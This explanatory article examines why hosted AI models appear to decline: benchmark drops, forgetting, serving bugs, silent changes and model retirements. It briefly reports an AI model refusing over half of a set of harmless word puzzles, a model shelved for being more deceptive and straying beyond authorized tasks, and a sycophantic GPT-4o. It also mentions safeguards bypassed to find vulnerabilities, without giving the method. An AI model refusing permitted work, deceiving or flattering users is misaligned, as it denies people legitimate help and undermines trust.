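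It's unclear whether the MRCR score has recovered, because the long-context section of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covers only GraphWalks. Opus 4.8 did much better than both predecessors on all four versions of GraphWalks, which makes a general weakness with long inputs unlikely. But it may still be unable to find the fourth of several similar poems, since Opus 4.7 failed at that despite improving on most of GraphWalks.

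The release of Opus 4.7 did not lower the best available score on MRCR, because Opus 4.6 stayed on sale. Customers who had been using Opus 4.6 for this kind of retrieval got worse results if they switched to 4.7. Without Opus 4.6, the best scores in Anthropic's comparison would have been 79.3% at 256,000 tokens and 36.6% at a million, both from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Smaller drops in Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 also appeared to get slightly worse at searching the web, but on at least one test the drop came from how Anthropic ran it. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of facts, Opus 4.6 first scored 91.3% and Opus 4.7 89.1%. The test harness compressed Opus 4.6's working notes after 50,000 tokens and Opus 4.7's after 200,000. When Anthropic later reran both models with the same token limit and no compression, Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 89.4%. Each score has a margin of error of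 nearly two points, so neither comparison shows a clear difference.

On BrowseComp, another search test, the score fell from 83.7% to 79.3%. Anthropic advised customers to try both models on their own tasks, since the newer one often used fewer tokens.

Refusals can also look like lost ability. The blogger thezvi quotes results from the independent tester Lech Mazur, who gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 word puzzles. Opus 4.7 refused more than half of them, which sharply lowered its score. On the puzzles it answered, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6, so refusals explain most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. The score also fell from 80.6 to 72.8 in another of Mazur's tests, which refusals did not affect. This is better evidence of a real decline, though it comes from one test.

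### The dispute over GPT-4

People began arguing about the difference between changed behavior and lost ability in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to their study, traced the prime-number result to a changed default guess, as described earlier.

The programming result caused a similar argument. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. They describe this as drift without any version change, but the 2023 study compared two dated versions of the model.

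According to the reply, the study had tested whether the whole answer would run, not whether the code was correct. The June version often put formatting marks around its code. A person would copy the code from between the marks, but a computer running the entire answer would report an error. The 10% therefore measured how well the output suited one automatic test, and was a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could program.

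This reply is convincing about both results, because each drop has a specific explanation that doesn't involve losing a skill. It does not prove that the June version was as capable as the March version at everything, and OpenAI did not claim that it was. If a customer's software passed GPT-4's answers straight to a computer, it would still have broken in June. The fix was easy, but someone first had to notice the problem and find its cause.

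### Forgetting during further training

Some losses do occur inside the model, through a process researchers call forgetting. Training on new material adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that material. Many skills share the same weights, so an adjustment that helps a new skill can damage an old one. If the training examples no longer include the old skill, nothing in training corrects the damage.

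Some of the clearest evidence comes from the game experiments described earlier. KataGo got worse at ordinary Go after training against ring attacks, and the simulated runner got worse against its normal opponent after training against a strange one. In both cases the later program was developed directly from the earlier one and tested on the same task, so forgetting explains the decline much better than a change in the test would.

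Researchers have also produced forgetting in language models, but they disagree about how to predict it. Sheng and Lu describe two studies from 2025 that measured how far additional training moved a model's output probabilities from their starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicted forgetting strongly and consistently, but Howard Chen and colleagues found it to be a limited and inconsistent predictor. Both studies used controlled training experiments, so they show that forgetting happens but not how much occurs in commercial releases.

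Forgetting also can't explain every difference between versions. A company may train a new model from scratch, and that model doesn't start with the old one's skills, so it can't forget them. Outsiders often don't know whether a new version was trained from scratch or built from the old one.

### Trade-offs in post-training

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and behave in certain ways, a stage called post-training. They have limited time and computing power for it, so they have to choose which skills to prioritize. A skill can get worse because nobody worked on it, or because a habit that helps with one task hurts another.

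In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to developers that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5, and said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. An executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so the admission is good evidence that OpenAI saw a decline. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because GPT-4.5 was a different and probably much larger model. To test whether post-training caused the decline, an experiment would have to change only the post-training.

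The mixed results for Opus 4.7 fit the same explanation, since coding improved while some puzzle and search scores fell. They fit other explanations as well, including the new thinking system. (Anthropic also tried to reduce the model's hacking ability on purpose, which is a different matter from an accidental loss.)

### Changed defaults and old prompts

A new version may keep a skill but behave differently by default, as GPT-4 did with the prime numbers. A change in the default effort setting can have a similar effect. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to "extra high" effort by default when Opus 4.7 came out, but the default for Opus 5.5 is medium. A customer who compares two versions without checking the setting may be comparing a model that reasons at length with one that answers quickly.

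Prompts can also go out of date. Customers often adjust a prompt for months until it works well with one model, and the result may depend on that model's quirks. Anthropic told customers to revise their prompts for Opus 4.7, warning that those written for earlier models could produce unexpected results because the new model follows instructions literally where its predecessors interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. One user whom thezvi quotes disliked the model at first but found it "much better than 4.6 on all fronts" after changing the instructions. This is an anecdote, but it fits Anthropic's description.

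Chishti and colleagues found similar problems when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable between versions, while tasks that required data in a strict format were more likely to break. For instance, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote a program in JavaScript instead of Python. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times through Claude's website, so the test can show what kinds of breakage occur but not how often.

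They recommend that customers write down what a model's output must satisfy, test each kind of task separately, and reject an update that fails on any of them. A single failure may be chance, so each test should be run several times. If a task still fails after the customer has revised the prompt and raised the effort setting, the new version may have lost the skill.

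## Can a model get worse while its weights stay the same?

Some users of Anthropic's Claude got worse results from unchanged models in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. In 2024, when people complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file "never changes" and that every server ran the same software, in a statement Willison quotes on his blog. Nothing since then suggests that Anthropic altered its model files, but the software around them has changed often, sometimes for the worse.

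### Between the weights and the user

Before a hosted model processes a user's request, the provider's software adds standing instructions (the system prompt) and as much of the earlier conversation as it keeps. It also sets an effort level and sends the request to a group of servers. The processors there use the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and sampling software picks one. These two steps repeat for every token in the answer. A change at any of these stages can alter the answer, even if the weights stay the same.

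Numerical precision can also affect a model's output. A processor can store each number in 16 or 32 bits, and fewer bits mean more rounding. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. A provider can quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory. Users then get answers from a slightly different copy, even though the original file is unchanged.

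Some variation is normal because the calculation for one request depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They also say providers might quietly switch to lighter models at busy hours, but they don't show that any do. Changes to the system prompt are better documented. In three incidents in 2025, users of xAI's Grok on the social network X got a model with altered instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

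### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users thought it had become worse at programming. A senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had canceled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

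In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| In force | Change | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
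| April 16 to April 20 | Length limit in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The changes also affected two related products, but not Anthropic's API, which customers' own programs use to send requests to a model. A developer who used Opus 4.6 through the API with a different harness would have avoided all three changes. Performance fell for Claude Code users even though the best available performance stayed the same.

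Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back. Most stayed on medium, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

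Some users suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude to save computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic denied this and has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can't verify its motives, and lowering the default effort does save computing power. But Anthropic announced the change, so it wasn't secret. It was partly intentional, since Anthropic knew from its own tests that the new default would give slightly worse answers.

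The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also stores recently processed input in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached input expires and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by removing the old reasoning once.

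Because of a bug, the software removed the reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than they expected.

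Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) disagreed because he had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one user, but people with many long projects probably ran into the bug far more often than an average over all sessions suggests.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and had found no harm in several weeks of testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. When a company runs many evaluations, a few scores will drop by chance. A drop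 in both models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic doesn't report how many items the test had, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why three faults looked like one decline

The three changes affected different users at different times. Someone who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session idle for an hour would have had no trouble until April 16. Someone who used the default effort and took long breaks would have had trouble from March 4 to April 10. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three faults was active for people who had installed the update.

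These two users would have disagreed about when the decline began, what it looked like and whether it had happened at all. Together, such reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in the model. Explanations were also harder to test because the problems overlapped. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, sessions that had been idle were still losing their reasoning, so a user could easily have concluded that effort had never been the problem.

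Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. An automated test that opens a new session and works straight through will never trigger a bug that requires an hour's pause. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hindered the investigation. One changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

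The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Once engineers suspected it, they needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They later asked two models to review the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence.

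### The serving faults of August and September 2025

The earlier problems were in the servers, so they affected API customers too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also describes three overlapping faults.

The first began on August 5, when the system started sending some requests for Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the original request.

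The share of misdirected requests also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two companies using the same model in the same week could therefore have had very different experiences.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

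These dates match a notice that Willison (2025) quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, so the two accounts probably describe the same fault. According to the notice, some requests to Opus 4.1 got worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28, after Anthropic updated its serving software. Anthropic does not say what share of Opus requests was affected. Willison thought the case was notable because complaints about declining models are often unfounded.

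The third fault involved numerical precision. When Claude picks its next token, the sampling software normally considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. On the TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the best token.

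Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens could return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

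Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step did not always ruin the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

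### Silent changes behind a fixed name

Anthropic eventually disclosed these faults, but a provider could change a model without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes with a very cheap test. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models from ten companies, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from hour to hour, but their daily averages should hardly move if the model hasn't changed. The researchers flagged only jumps far outside a model's usual variation. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single small step of further training.

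They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 models they tracked on OpenAI's own service. They observed those 19 models for a combined total of almost seven years, so the true rate for OpenAI was probably below about 0.4 changes per model per year. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, refused to give details of suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

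A flagged change means only that the output shifted. The cause could be new hardware, and in one case was probably a cosmetic change to the tokenizer. The test can't detect changes in a product such as Claude Code, because it doesn't go through the product, and Anthropic was not among the ten companies.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a more dramatic change. An AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering questions, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the agent gradually came to favor the approaches that won. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the agent's later preferences on another. In May 2026 this effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o, it was exactly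 zero in all eight runs.

Liu concludes that a silent update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation, but there are others. The requests went through a proxy service called api2d, which could have started sending them to a different model. On June 27 Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, and the effect was as strong as in May. If OpenAI had caused the change, it would have had to reverse it within weeks.

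Resellers are known to swap models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models sold by three unofficial services, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. This doesn't prove that Liu's proxy swapped the model, but any result from a reseller is weak evidence about the company that made the model.

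The other explanation is a failure in the experiment's software. The agent picked its approaches partly at random, so runs should have differed slightly even if the judge had no preferences. An effect of exactly zero every time suggests that the judge's verdicts were not reaching the agent. Most of Liu's runs with a DeepSeek judge and most of one large batch with a Qwen judge also showed zero effect, which a change to GPT-4o can't explain. In a separate test, GPT-4o also scored zero for accuracy, and Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact".

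Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's service from June to December 2025 and found no change. Their tracking ended before Liu's experiment, so it can't rule out a later change. But the proxy and the experiment's software are both more likely causes than a temporary change detected only in Liu's experiment.

### Telling a decline from noise or rising expectations

Users can also become harder to please. Axios mentions a rival explanation for the Claude complaints, that people notice a tool's flaws more as they get used to it, even if it seemed magical at first. Users may also start giving the tool harder work.

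OpenAI found some evidence that this can happen when it investigated complaints about Codex, its coding tool, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But users were also connecting more outside tools, and more of their sessions were long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary. Each summary makes the model less accurate. These changes in use could make results worse even if every server was working correctly.

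A fixed set of tasks, run with fixed settings, removes the effect of rising expectations and harder work. It still has to be large enough. Suppose a service solves 80% of tasks and someone wants to detect a fall to 77%. If the tests before and after use separate random samples, each needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tasks. Here *p*₁ is 0.80 and *p*₂ is 0.77. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is

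*n* = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900 tasks per version

With only 500 tasks per version, a test would have about a one in five chance of detecting the fall. A user's impression from a dozen prompts is almost no evidence of whether the model has declined, unless the decline is very large.

Running the same tasks on both versions needs fewer of them, because only the flips then matter. If *b* is the share of negative flips and *c* the share of positive flips,

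*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

With 6% negative flips and 3% positive flips, the fall is still three points, but about 780 tasks are enough. Fewer tasks are needed because neither version can get a harder sample by chance. The size of this reduction depends on how often the two versions agree. If their successes were unrelated, 18.4% of tasks would be negative flips and 15.4% positive flips, and the formula would again give about 2,900 tasks.

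Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect. Suppose the same service has an 80% success rate and every request sent to the wrong server fails. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, as at first with Sonnet 4, the overall score drops by only 0.64 points, and detecting the drop would take separate samples of about 62,000 tasks each. If 16% are misdirected, the score drops by 12.8 points and about 180 tasks per sample are enough. Many misdirected requests probably still succeeded, which would make the fault even harder to detect. User reports that identify the server and the time can reveal such a fault sooner than an average score.

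A tester can locate a fault by running the same tasks through both the product and the API, with the same model and effort level. If performance drops only in the product, the fault is probably in the harness, as in April 2026, but if it drops in both, the fault is probably in the servers or the model. The tasks should include long sessions with breaks of more than an hour, because some people work that way.

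## What is lost when a model is retired or withdrawn?

A hosted model stays available only as long as its provider runs it. Anthropic ended the faults in Claude by repairing its software, but customers can't restore a model that its provider has retired. Retired models are usually weaker than the newest ones, so a retirement seldom lowers the best benchmark score available to the public. It can still deprive some people of something they need, such as a style of conversation or a way to check a published experiment.

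### From release to retirement

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a deprecated model running until its retirement date, after which requests for it return an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a legacy stage, for a model that no longer gets updates but may not have a retirement date yet.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized versions. Previews may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

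| Model and service | Notice | Switched off | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's API | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's API | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 |

GPT-4o is generally available in the API, so 92 days' notice is about half the stated minimum. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason in its notice, and a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum about the shortfall. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the same day, and it recommends one small model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement for all four.

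In a larger shutdown on October 23, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first snapshot of GPT-4o and several early reasoning models, including o1 and o4-mini. Newer models do better than these on almost any test, so the best available performance on most tasks probably didn't drop.

A company can switch off a model and keep its weights. OpenAI tells developers that they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI could offer this only if it had kept the weights.

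Customers who have fine-tuned a model can lose more. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, and OpenAI keeps the resulting weights. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so the October shutdown included customers' versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These customers may still have their training examples, but OpenAI is closing the service they would need to train a replacement. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027, eight days before the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o shut down. After that, customers will have to find a newer model that can do the job from instructions alone or do the training elsewhere.

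Prompts are easier to keep, because they are only text. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own programs. But a prompt written for a retired model may work badly with its successor, as some customers found with Opus 4.7. Settings can disappear too. Anthropic removed temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026.

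Retiring Claude Opus 4.6 could lower the best available performance at finding one of several similar passages in a long document. Opus 4.6 scored far higher on this task than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says it will retire the older model no sooner than February 5, 2027. If no newer Anthropic model matches Opus 4.6 by the time it is retired, the best performance available from Anthropic will fall. If no rival's model matches it either, the best performance available anywhere will fall too.

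### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Sam Altman assured them that they would get plenty of notice before any future retirement.

In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, from the API on February 17, 2026. The dated snapshots of GPT-4o stayed in the API, although a VentureBeat headline called the change the end of API access to GPT-4o.

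On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. That gave people fifteen days' notice, which was not the ample notice they had been promised. Business customers could use the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI's main argument for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Free users had lost access to the model in August, so if OpenAI was counting all its users, the figure understates the model's popularity among those who could still choose it.

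These users valued GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some used it to develop creative ideas. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's tone. Many were still dissatisfied, and one wrote that every model can say "I love you" but "Only GPT-4o made me feel it."

Part of this loss was deliberate. GPT-5.2 had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the social relationships that some people had formed with GPT-4o. Critics had also called one version of GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to agree. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

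Whether these users lost a capability depends on the task. GPT-5.2 may well have given them better advice. But if the task is to hold a conversation that these users find warm, the best performance available to them probably fell, and ordinary benchmarks would not detect the drop. A blind comparison by former users could have tested this, but it would now have to use one of the remaining API snapshots, which may not behave like the version they knew.

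Some developers who used other retired models also needed consistency more than quality. A more capable image model is little help to someone who needs new pictures to match the old ones. On OpenAI's forum, one developer warned that losing an image model might break the visual identity of a game. Another asked the company to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter."

### Studies that nobody can rerun

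In March 2023 OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model for writing programs. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding tool.) In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI offered access to researchers who applied, but only for a limited time.

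Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that OpenAI would maintain snapshots of newer models for only three months, but it kept the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 until March 2026 and the June 2023 snapshot until October 2026. Now that both are gone, outsiders can no longer use OpenAI's API to repeat the comparison behind the dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse, and have to rely on the answers people saved.

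The number of affected studies has grown with the use of commercial models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They found 20,575 that used a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 24, 2026:

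- 14,723 of these papers (71.6%) used at least one model that its provider had deprecated.
- 7,067 (34.3%) used at least one that its provider had shut down.
- 1,348 (6.6%) had lost every such model they used.

The 34.3% includes papers that compared several models, so researchers could still rerun parts of many of them. But the count predates the October shutdown. In the collection, 6,513 papers named GPT-4 and 3,513 named GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the share with at least one unavailable model is probably much higher now. The matching is also uncertain. Only 14% of the mentions gave an exact snapshot, so Dong and colleagues had to assign retirement dates to many papers based on a general name such as "GPT-4".

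Medical researchers have the same problem. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of 50 common models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these uses, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Peer review takes up part of the short time a model is available. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

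Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, which was correct at the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini account for another 1,426 papers in their table. If all of these appeared within two years of January 14, 2027, the share would be

(3,715 + 1,426) / 8,931 ≈ 58%

The true share will be somewhat lower if some of the papers are older, or higher if other models have received dates since.

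Wolfrath and colleagues used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, through Microsoft's Azure service, to find the model names in the abstracts. OpenAI will remove that snapshot from its own API in January, so it may also become impossible to repeat their count exactly. Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4, which has open weights.

Missing code and data prevent more studies from being reproduced than retired models do, at least in software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles. Fifty could not be rerun because essential code or data had not been published. Five studies were eventually found fit to reproduce, of which two were partly reproduced and none fully. Deprecated models were a problem in at least four studies. Better record-keeping would therefore make more research reproducible than longer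 support for models would, though it can't help where the model itself is essential.

Researchers can use a newer model to test a general claim, such as the claim that including examples in a prompt improves the answers. But if the new result differs, they can't tell whether the original study was flawed or the models differ. A finding specific to GPT-4 is even harder to check without GPT-4.

Saved outputs can still help answer some questions after a model is withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports losing access to four of its eight models a month after the measurements were taken, but several analyses could be repeated from 293 saved raw outputs. Another researcher could check those outputs for scoring errors, but could not use them to find out how the missing models would answer a reworded question.

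### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the more speculative possibility that retirement matters to the models themselves. The company also interviews each model about its preferences before retiring it.

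Storing a model's weights costs little, but keeping the model ready to answer requests takes processors and maintenance. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and that it has to retire old models to make room for new ones.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights makes a retirement reversible in principle, but it doesn't commit the company to restoring access or to acting on what a model says in its interview. The promise covers the company's lifetime, so it doesn't settle what would happen to the weights after a bankruptcy. Keeping the weights also doesn't preserve the knowledge of how to build the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but said that Anthropic still had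 to find practical ways to preserve access.

Anthropic has kept one retired model available. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for all paying users, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. API users, including researchers, have to request access. The company says it is not committing to do the same for every model.

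### Withdrawals for safety or security

A provider can also lose or give up the right to offer its best system. Three cases in 2026 had different effects:

| System | What changed | For whom | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Available frontier fell | All users | June 12 to July 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Available frontier fell | Selected partners | From June 12; at least 14 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No fall, but a possible rise came later | Everyone outside OpenAI | At most about seven weeks |
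| Waymo's freeway rides | Available frontier for driverless travel fell | Waymo's passengers | From November; at least a week |

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same weights, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available to selected organizations that defend software against attack.

On June 12, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that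 the company's other models were unaffected.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order withdrew everything Fable 5 did best in order to block something other models could still do.

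How far available capability fell depended on the task and the user. Where Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did a job as well as Fable 5, the best available performance did not fall. Mythos 5's users may have had a closer substitute in the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had deprecated on June 9 but not switched off.

Access also returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 on June 30, so foreign partners waited longer than the first American ones.

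Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sends them to Opus 4.8. The most capable model was available again, but some programmers probably got slightly worse performance than in the three days before the order.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

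Customers never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so they did not lose it. They still had GPT-6 Astra, whose September release Axios covered in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was released on November 17, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product support. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an improvement, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for one, depending on which day in October its release was planned for.

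#### Waymo

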